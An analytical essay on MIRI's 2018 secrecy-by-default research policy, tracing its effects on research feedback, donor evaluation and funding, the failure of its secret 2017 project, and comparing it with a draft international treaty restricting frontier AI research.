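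AI companies still act as if some secrets are worth keeping. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main conclusions, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which depended on the missing material, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

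*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) is a letter dated 4 December from Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee. Anthropic had declined to give the committee the full report. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing it, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December so that Parliament could judge the risks.

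Anthropic knows better than outsiders how quickly competitors would find its methods themselves, so its redactions are some evidence that rediscovery is not immediate even now. They are weak evidence that secrets last for years, because a company in a close race can benefit from keeping an idea to itself for three months and gives up little by doing so. MIRI was prepared for much longer delays, and it faced the drawbacks of secrecy throughout them.

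## What secrecy did to the research and to outside judgement of it

MIRI accepted these drawbacks because it expected secrecy to make its research faster. In the 2018 announcement, Nate Soares predicted "a significant net speed-up", mainly because researchers would stop shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. Outsiders can hardly check that prediction because the policy hid the research.

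### Thinking without an audience

Soares argued that researchers who look only for alignment ideas that are fine to share with everybody rule out every idea that is only probably safe, which he believed was a massive part of the search. His evidence was researchers' reports from closed rooms and retreats, but a retreat differs from an ordinary working week in many ways besides confidentiality. Two years later, MIRI said its staff had noticed that small research retreats produced unusually many productive conversations, and it presumed that much of the energy came from the retreats' novelty and time limit. Some of the free thinking that researchers credited to secrecy may therefore have come from a week away with good colleagues. MIRI could have tested this by holding some retreats whose participants were free to repeat what they heard, but it has not reported doing so.

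Soares also wrote that researchers spend a lot of attention imagining how their work will look to others, and that this is hard to appreciate until one spends a long time in a closed room, knowing that nothing said there will get out soon. A group can get some of the benefit of a closed room without secrecy. MIRI encouraged its researchers to worry less about a wide audience even in their public work, and not to shape ideas to make them easy to defend.

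Ben Pace, commenting under Bensinger's link to the announcement, found the argument about focus convincing. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone from 1945 had given him confidence in his own judgement. But in those years Grothendieck also worked out a theory of measure, and later learned in Paris that Henri Lebesgue had published essentially the same theory more than forty years earlier.

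Andrew Wiles is a better example for MIRI. He worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, telling almost nobody, and announced a proof in June 1993. The review revealed a gap he had missed, and he needed about a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. Working in seclusion suited the search for a proof, but he still needed other people to check it. Wiles also knew what he was trying to prove, so he could judge his own progress much better than researchers who are still looking for the right question.

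There is some evidence from AI companies that people choose their research partly by what they expect to be able to publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described the company's publication review as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look, not whether it was right. The former employee said the reviews affected which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend a lot of time on something the company may never let them publish.

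This is one anonymous account, but it describes a plausible mechanism, nearly the reverse of MIRI's. OpenAI's researchers wanted to publish and feared that the company would refuse, whereas MIRI's researchers feared that publishing would do harm. MIRI's rule eased that fear by making it normal not to publish. A company that adopted the same default would not help its researchers in this way, because many of them want publications for their careers.

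### Demski's verdict

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, came to the opposite conclusion from Soares about how secrecy affects the speed of research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), posted after MIRI closed its agent foundations team, he wrote that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this "slows down the research significantly", though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

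Researchers who publish learn whether their work is any good from reviewers, from readers who spot mistakes, and from people who try to use the result and find that it doesn't work. Soares had expected the software projects to need less of this feedback, because the work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did. The Haskell type checker also gave instant feedback, but it cannot check whether a program has much to do with alignment.

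Demski's verdict is an impression, like the 2018 reports from inside MIRI, and he gave it in a post asking for money to continue his research, which he hoped to make more open. But he had done both public and private work at MIRI and was judging years under the policy, while the 2018 reports came from people about to adopt it. He also found it hard to see how secret work would ever do any good. The idea at MIRI was always that if the researchers came up with something good enough, something would happen, but what would happen was unclear, "at least to me". He still thought some work should be secret, by which he meant, roughly, dangerous capabilities work.

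Researchers also learn from writing for other people. Soares acknowledged that researchers became less confused while writing "Logical Induction", but in setting out the policy he treated exposition mainly as a distraction. He had some reason to, since he thought his own academic papers did a bad job of explaining what he had been confused about, and he apologised for them in a footnote. He knew of no venue in AI where a researcher could report being a little less confused than before, and such results tend to sound obvious once stated.

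Outsiders could still offer useful criticism. Under Bensinger's link, John Maxwell suggested that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" in two senses. In machine learning it means finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two have little in common and often call for quite different algorithms. MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation at the time, so he was questioning its central concept. Its researchers may well have had an answer, but Maxwell could not examine the work to see whether his objection applied.

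Whether freer thinking makes up for weaker feedback depends on how often research goes wrong. Suppose one research direction in five is good, and a group tries directions until it reaches a good one. On average it will try four bad ones first. If outside critics expose each bad direction after six months, the group loses two years, while a closed group that takes a year to notice each one loses four.

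To break even, the closed group must choose better directions, with one in three good, so that it tries only two bad ones on average before a good one. Soares was in effect claiming such an improvement when he wrote that the ideas his colleagues avoided might include most of the deep ones. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how many of MIRI's directions were good or how quickly it abandoned the bad ones.

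MIRI's experience in 2020 suggests that faster feedback was valuable even without outsiders. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups in the countryside. They reported shorter feedback cycles, better experiments and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was to turn away from the 2017 projects. These are again the researchers' own reports, but they concern secret work, so they fit Demski's view that slow feedback was part of the problem.

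### Secrecy inside a team

Secrecy can also weaken feedback between people who work together, as Kwa found on the small team that Soares mentored in 2022 and 2023. Soares withheld most of his specific ideas about how minds work because he thought they were close to capabilities insights. By Kwa's account, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them but thought that good researchers could do without them and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Kwa thought full access to the ideas would probably have made the project more successful.

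Team members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but they understood that they needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the project's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, they could not easily tell which ideas were whose. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it came from. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing at all.

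When the team eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, the former MIRI researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to other computer scientists' ideas to make easy discoveries likely.

Kwa blamed other things besides secrecy. Nobody on the team had much research experience, and the project produced too few concrete problems to work on. Soares was hard to communicate with and met the team for about four hours a day in one week out of six, when Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week. Kwa suggested working in public until the results became impressive and then going private. One reader objected that this is "not how information theory works", presumably because people could use the early publications to work out what came next. Kwa replied that machine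 learning researchers do not act on everything they could in theory deduce, and that withholding the first impressive paper would probably matter a good deal.

One of Kwa's interviewers had heard a different complaint from former MIRI employees, that managers had asked them to build a component whose ultimate purpose they did not understand. Kwa had heard similar complaints, though they did not apply to his own team, which had to find its problems from scratch. This is hearsay, but it fits Jessica Taylor's account of compartmentalisation at MIRI. An engineer who does not know what a component is for may not notice that it is the wrong one to build.

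### Trainees and collaborators

MIRI expected to have trouble recruiting, but Donald Hobson thought it had overlooked people who were not yet researchers. He reasoned that AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs had not yet entered the field. A bright student who hopes to work at MIRI in five years reads its papers, partly to find out whether the work suits them, and if they join, they have already been thinking along the right lines for years. Under the new policy, such a student could read about logical induction but not about the software projects.

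MIRI's workshops were a partial substitute, but they reached only people MIRI invited, and the pandemic seems to have ended them. Kwa's experience also suggests that newcomers needed more than a workshop. He advised anyone in a similar position to have a few years of research experience and to start with a better understanding of Soares's views than he had. Newcomers would have found it difficult to get that understanding, because Soares kept some of his views private even from the people he was mentoring.

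Pace, who supported the policy, called it a very bad strategy for building a field, but accepted this because MIRI had decided to focus entirely on research progress for at least a few years. David Manheim knew a similar problem from biosecurity, where people hesitate to discuss in public how to prevent the things that worry them, in case they give someone ideas. He wrote that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses imposes "a real cost". MIRI's policy let its researchers discuss their work with each other, at least in principle, but further limited what they could say to anyone else.

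### Larks's reviews

Donors also had trouble judging MIRI's work. A writer using the name Larks published yearly surveys of AI safety organisations to help donors, judging each organisation mainly by comparing its research output with its budget. In December 2018, a month after MIRI announced the policy, Larks found it very awkward to deal with, because MIRI had published almost nothing that year apart from a few pieces such as *Embedded Agency*.

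Larks thought donors faced a dilemma, because funding secret research on the researchers' word that it is important may mean paying charlatans, while refusing may push honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for the sake of money. Larks thought MIRI was in exactly the kind of situation where extreme secrecy might be necessary, but listed other explanations for its silence. MIRI might have failed to produce anything publishable, its staff might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and hiding it.

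The next year Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested they at least believed in their work. But many talented, reclusive teams have spent years on something pointless.

Suppose a donor thinks a group has a 20 per cent chance of making a major advance within two years. If the group normally publishes, the donor might put the chance of a publication at 90 per cent after an advance and 10 per cent without one. Two years of silence should then lower the donor's estimate to about 3 per cent, and a publication should raise it to about 69 per cent. If the group would stay silent either way, the estimate stays at 20 per cent however long the donor waits. This helps a failing group and denies a successful one credit for its work.

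Larks considered a few remedies. Donors could rely on the researchers' character, but Larks did not think MIRI, or many other organisations, met the very high standard this would require. Major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones, though Larks had seen no sign of such an arrangement. Employees might also be willing to expose misconduct while still protecting dangerous ideas.

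A LessWrong reader who had long recommended giving to MIRI defended it in a comment on the 2019 survey. The reader did not think outsiders had checked MIRI's work much more closely when it was open. Most academics and companies had ignored it, and the few people who engaged with it, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, had mostly said they did not see why it would work. MIRI had also been cautious with real results, and had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. The reader had found most of MIRI's papers confusing until *Embedded Agency* explained what they were for, so a few years without explanations did not seem like a great loss to them.

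The reply is convincing about misconduct, of which nobody had offered any evidence, but weaker on whether the research was any good. Christiano's and Dai's doubts were a form of feedback that people cannot give on a particular project if they have seen none of it. The reader also relied heavily on MIRI's yearly reports about itself, and was somewhat reassured that Soares's latest one was rather negative. The reader feared that without such reports, outsiders might learn only after five years that MIRI had long been losing faith in the work. MIRI justified the reader's trust on this point a year later, when it reported that its main project had failed.

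Yet the same reader thought that secrecy was "currently pretty bad" for public debate. The reader wrote that people who worry about existential risk were noticing all the good reasons for secrecy but not planning how public discussion would continue once they stopped thinking out loud.

A researcher whom MIRI funded suggested a simpler approach in the same discussion. The researcher said donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone, without ruling it out for having a nondisclosure policy. The researcher compared secret work to a charity's overheads, which do no direct good but don't show that the charity is bad. A donor would divide MIRI's public results by its whole budget and treat anything useful in the secret work as a bonus. This method underrates a group whose best work is secret, but it also keeps groups from improving their rating by hinting at discoveries.

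Larks had taken a similar approach. After MIRI announced that its main project had largely failed, Larks wrote that the news did not significantly change their assessment, because they had never given MIRI much credit for the secret research. Donors who had believed in that research had more reason to reconsider.

### Claims that nobody can check

MIRI's case illustrates a general problem. Someone who claims to hold a dangerous insight cannot prove it by publishing the insight, because publication would cause the harm they fear. An honest researcher and a deluded one, who may be just as sincere, can therefore make the same claim.

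In an online exchange about MIRI, one commenter argued that people like Yudkowsky still need money to work. The commenter said that Yudkowsky had shown in his public writing that he understood the alignment problem, and that the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had then given him something like academic tenure. The commenter thought this reasonable, as long as people did not also take instructions from him that depended on beliefs he would not explain. Another participant replied that many people in AI claim to have important secrets, and that without some evidence, outsiders should assume there is practically no chance that any particular researcher's secrets are enough to produce AGI.

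The second participant also listed ways to offer evidence without giving the secret away, such as demonstrating what it makes possible. In 1535 the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia had a secret method for solving certain cubic equations, and Antonio Maria Fior challenged him to a contest in which each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's within hours, which showed everyone that he had a method without revealing it. MIRI could not easily do the same, because its results were ways of thinking more clearly about a question and, by Soares's own account, gave it little to demonstrate.

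A third party can also examine the secret and report on it, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026. That works if the examiner is competent and can keep the secret, and if the company does not control too much of what the examiner says. The remaining suggestion was to do public work that is impressive in the way the secret work is supposed to be. MIRI had done such work in logical induction, but that was mathematics, and the main secret projects involved software.

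MIRI could have kept its research secret and still let people judge it later. In 1676 Newton put a scrambled sentence about calculus in a letter meant for Leibniz, so that he could afterwards show what he had known. A research group today can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a document, and release the document years later. Anyone can then check that the document matches the code. This proves only that the document existed when the code was published, and readers still have to wait for its release to judge whether the idea was any good.

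### Money

Soares had predicted that donors would be harder to attract when they could see less of the work. The earliest evidence is ambiguous. According to MIRI (2018), the fundraiser that opened four days after the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 donors, meeting its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million. The previous year's fundraiser had raised about $2.5 million from roughly 350 donors, so the total fell by more than 60 per cent while the number of donors hardly changed. Cryptocurrency investors had been unusually generous in 2017, and the collapse in cryptocurrency prices in 2018 probably explains more of the fall than the new policy does.

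In 2019 MIRI aimed to raise $1 million and raised about $600,000. It later mentioned the nondisclosure policy as one possible reason for the shortfall, along with others such as cryptocurrency prices and changes in American tax law.

The policy did less to deter MIRI's largest funders. Open Philanthropy made a new grant in February 2019, less than three months after the announcement, and added to it that November. MIRI (2020) then announced its largest grant until then, $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy over two years. About $1.46 million of this came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. With the rest of the 2019 grant, MIRI would receive $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

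In 2020 MIRI also received $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy supplied more than two-thirds of the total. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter, explaining that it had already received strong support and would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports larger gifts. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, to be spent over several years, and Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million. The gifts came five months after MIRI announced that its main secret project had failed. By the end of 2021, Larks put MIRI's reserves at about $30 million, enough for roughly five years, compared with a year and a half in 2018. MIRI's total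 funding therefore did not suffer as Soares had expected, although nobody can tell how much more it might have raised by publishing.

The public knows little about what these funders could see. When Open Philanthropy announced the 2020 grant, it wrote that it had set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee, and that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups, which were largely about published work. The foundation had been sceptical of MIRI's research in 2016 and became more favourable the next year, after an outside machine learning researcher reviewed logical induction very positively. Committee members may have learned something about the secret projects in private, which the policy allowed, but neither MIRI nor the foundation has said so.

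The anonymous investor had also given MIRI $1.01 million in 2017, before the policy. Much of the money for the secret research therefore came from people who had formed their opinion of MIRI while it was still publishing. A new group that was secretive from the start would have no published record to help it raise money.

Larks had said that a research organisation should first be funded by people who know it well and later, when it has results that strangers can verify, by a larger number of less expert donors. Between 2018 and 2021 MIRI's funding moved in the opposite direction. Larks had also warned that a charity with large reserves no longer needs to convince donors of its value, which was largely true of MIRI by 2021.

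## How the withheld research ended and what MIRI did next

When MIRI began its new research directions in 2017, it called them very preliminary and planned to keep them out of public view at least until late that year, partly to lower the risk of bringing AGI slightly closer. The 2018 policy made this temporary secrecy the default. Two years later, MIRI chose to end its largest secret project, although it had enough money to continue.

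### From "steady progress" to failure

In December 2019, Soares reported that the year's progress had been slower than expected but steady. He felt a little less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at an obstacle for hours, then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. But he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. He had expected exciting results sooner, and still expected them "reasonably soon". MIRI was confident enough to plan for about ten more research staff by the end of 2021, on top of the 20 it would have from February 2020.

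Soares judged progress mostly by how confused he felt. That is a natural measure for deconfusion, but a mistaken theory can also make a researcher feel less confused. A better test was whether the new frameworks produced results on central alignment problems, and they had not yet done so.

A year later, Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was inherently hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. He thought alignment researchers had only until AGI arrived, so a group whose work was going too slowly, whatever the cause, should switch to something that might still influence the first AGI systems.

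Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and thought MIRI might rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in its approach. But this would take time away from the search for better plans, so MIRI split up the staff involved. Some left, some tried to save the 2017 work, and others moved on to different experiments.

Soares's reason for giving up on the research was also a reason to worry less about releasing it. By 2020 he thought the project was moving too slowly to produce alignable foundations before AGI arrived. If he was right, outsiders would probably also have struggled to turn its half-finished ideas into more powerful AI in that time. He had accepted in 2018 that MIRI's results would do little for capabilities research if AGI was close.

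### Whether secrecy played a part

Soares did not name secrecy as a possible cause, but this is only weak evidence that it did no harm. He listed the causes in a single sentence, and "implementation failures" could easily include a bad way of working. He had also written the policy, so he was not an impartial judge of it.

Secrecy could most plausibly have harmed the research through poor execution, because it weakens feedback, as Demski argued. The figures do not suggest that it left the project short of money or staff. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy or could not evaluate MIRI without more published research. Yet MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, well above its estimate of $6.8 million. It had also hired eight of the roughly ten research staff it wanted by the end of 2019, with a ninth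 on the way, though nobody can tell whether the policy kept better candidates away.

If the problem was simply very hard, secrecy did not make it harder, but it limited how many people could try to solve it. Publishing the research might not have helped much, since few people outside MIRI were working on such questions in 2018.

A flawed theory is different, because critics can look for mistakes in an argument without running any code. If MIRI had published an outline in 2018, a critic might have raised an objection that MIRI took two years to find itself. Readers might equally have misread the outline in the way Soares complained about, and his researchers would have spent time replying.

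The failure alone is weak evidence of which of these happened, because ambitious research usually fails. Suppose a project like this would fail 80 per cent of the time if secrecy helps and 90 per cent if it hurts. Someone who first thought helping and hurting equally likely should raise the chance that secrecy hurts only from 50 to 53 per cent after seeing the project fail (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

MIRI could learn more from its notes and code, which should show when researchers made each important mistake and how long it took them to notice. It could also give the theory to a few trusted specialists who had not seen it. If they found a fatal flaw in an afternoon, secrecy had probably hurt the research a lot. If they found nothing wrong after a month, the difficulty of the problem or poor execution would look like a more likely cause of the failure. MIRI has not reported doing either.

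### What is known of the content

Since 2020, MIRI has added almost nothing to the public description of the work. The most specific account of the project's aim is still Soares's remark that it sought foundations for alignable AI without going through gradient descent. MIRI gave some support in 2021 and 2022 to the researchers who stayed to try to rescue the 2017 work, but it has not said how their attempt ended.

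As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the project contained any dangerous insight, or whether anyone has since found the same things. They also cannot learn much from its failure, because they know only that two of MIRI's leaders lost hope in it. If the theory was flawed, others should avoid it, but if MIRI carried out a good idea badly, somebody should try again. MIRI spent about $17 million in total between 2018 and 2020, an unknown share of it on this project.

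The 2018 policy made this outcome likely. Soares had described secrecy as a delay that would end when the ideas were clear enough to pass on easily, but an abandoned project never reaches that point. To release it, someone busy with other work has to write up old notes, check them for hazards and name a benefit to safety. Scientists who publish by default often leave failed work unpublished too, but nobody expects them to justify releasing it.

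### An employee's verdict

In 2025 a commenter complained that MIRI had withheld most of its work and asked for a list of its outputs and budgets. The commenter suggested that MIRI could at least give the hours spent, the type of project and whether it was still running for projects too dangerous to describe. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who stressed that he was giving his own opinion, replied that people made a little too much of the secrecy. He said MIRI did keep its research closed for fear of speeding up AI, but published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying every one.

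When pressed for successes and failures, Sabien named a "research push of 2020/2021" that tried out a speculative idea with many people. He thought it was absolutely the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

Sabien probably meant the 2017 projects. The dates fit poorly, since MIRI was already scaling those projects back in late 2020. But MIRI has described no other research effort of that size from those years, and its chief executive had also called the 2017 work a research push. Sabien may have been thinking of the last and largest phase of that work, or of the attempt to rescue it.

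The lack of results does not show that the research was a bad bet. But to agree that it was a good one, outsiders would need to know how likely the idea was to work when MIRI chose it, and how much it would have achieved. Sabien said that MIRI's estimates of its chances seemed pretty well calibrated, but he gave no list of past estimates. He also said that smaller and clearer projects had succeeded more often than larger or vaguer ones, which fits what MIRI has disclosed about this project.

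Sabien called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk", partly because its ideas had become basic to how other people discuss agency. Secret research cannot shape outside discussion in this way, so the comparison favours public work, although influencing other people is arguably most of what a research charity is for.

### From research to public warnings

MIRI closed that team in 2024. Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He planned to keep working on the tiling problem on his own. Soares had promised a paper on that problem in 2018.

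The closure was part of a larger change. MIRI began moving towards communications and policy in 2023 and announced the new strategy in early 2024. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had impressed MIRI's leaders more than some of them expected, and they had found the public more willing to listen to warnings about extinction. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In 2020, Soares had said much the same about a single project. MIRI now concluded that governments had to suspend frontier AI research.

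In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. By the end of that year MIRI had about seven people working full-time on communications and a team working on governance, and it supported only "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house (MIRI 2025).

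MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, raised $1,802,437 from individuals, about three times the 2019 figure. Matching funds brought the total to $3,409,437, or 56 per cent of the goal. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that later gifts helped to roughly triple its reserves. Openness may have made giving easier, but MIRI also had a bestseller, and the public was far more worried about AI than in 2019.

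MIRI does not appear to have repealed the 2018 rule. In December 2020 it still covered most of MIRI's other research. In 2025 Sabien mentioned the closed default as something MIRI had adopted "years ago", without suggesting that it had ended. The rule may remain in force, or staff may have stopped thinking about it. Either way, it now affects very little, because most of what MIRI produces is meant for the public. In late 2026 MIRI's updates page featured a news service called AI StopWatch and a memo collecting Chinese statements on AI governance.

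### A rule for everyone

MIRI still favors restricting dangerous research, but its governance team now wants governments to do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

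The draft limits computing power first. It measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, prohibits runs above 10²⁴ and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need

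10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

after four years, and would drop below the monitoring threshold a few months later. Anyone with a modest number of chips could then train it without asking. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years at the average rate.

The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that would escape monitoring, and improvements to AI chips. An international body would classify such research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and prevent prohibited research. Countries that signed could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

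An earlier draft, *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, listed all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning as restricted, which would probably have included MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent. The November version restricts such research only if it would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine the treaty's checks. MIRI's old project might still be restricted, depending on what it involved.

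| | MIRI's rule of 2018 | The draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | MIRI's staff | Everyone in the countries that sign |
| Risky research | Carry on, but keep the results internal | Stop it if prohibited, submit to monitoring if controlled |
| Who decides | MIRI | An international body that the US and China oversee |
| How outsiders can check | They cannot | Interviews, resident auditors and whistleblowers |

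Both the 2018 policy and the treaty's research limits have a precedent in the law on nuclear secrets. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, until officials decide otherwise. Scher and his co-authors cite this "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for their research limits. MIRI's researchers had accepted a voluntary version of it. Another part of the treaty is even closer to the 2018 wording. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the details of official tests on new AI models would be "secret by default" unless the head of the international body judged that releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

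The doctrine has done poorly at preventing independent rediscovery. In 1979 the American government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

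A treaty would make rediscovery less likely by reducing the number of people doing the research, which MIRI's silence could not do. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. In the earlier example of five outside groups, an insight had a 22 per cent chance of staying exclusive for three years. If the groups' combined rate of discovery fell to a tenth, that chance would rise to 86 per cent. Both the example and Scher's guess are speculative.

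The treaty would also restrict researchers more than the 2018 policy did. In 2018, a MIRI researcher could pursue a dangerous idea as long as the results stayed inside MIRI. Under the treaty, the same researcher might have to stop, or show the work to inspectors. The draft provides for penalties and for monitoring the employment of people who have worked on restricted topics. The earlier *Article IX* also included monitoring their whereabouts. Whistleblowers could report violations despite confidentiality clauses in their contracts. Scher warns that officials could misuse these powers for surveillance or political repression, or damage harmless research by applying them badly.

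Inspectors would find it as hard as MIRI did to separate dangerous research from useful research. Scher suggests that researchers register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication, but accepts that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Soares had given the same reason for keeping nearly everything internal. The treaty's controlled category lets officials monitor work while it continues, but they would still have to decide when to stop it.

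Enforcement would be weakest against groups like MIRI in 2018. Scher and his co-authors expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but concede that an alternative to machine learning might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Even in machine learning, about half of the new techniques behind two leading models of 2024 took the equivalent of fewer than eight top-end AI chips to develop, a number Scher considers effectively undetectable. He also says that secrets about algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

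No such treaty exists yet, and the proposal says governments lack the will to adopt one. The governance team works differently from the secrecy-by-default policy that Soares announced in 2018. Scher recognised that a paper on detecting secret AI projects might help people hide them, but published it after judging that the benefits far outweighed the risk.
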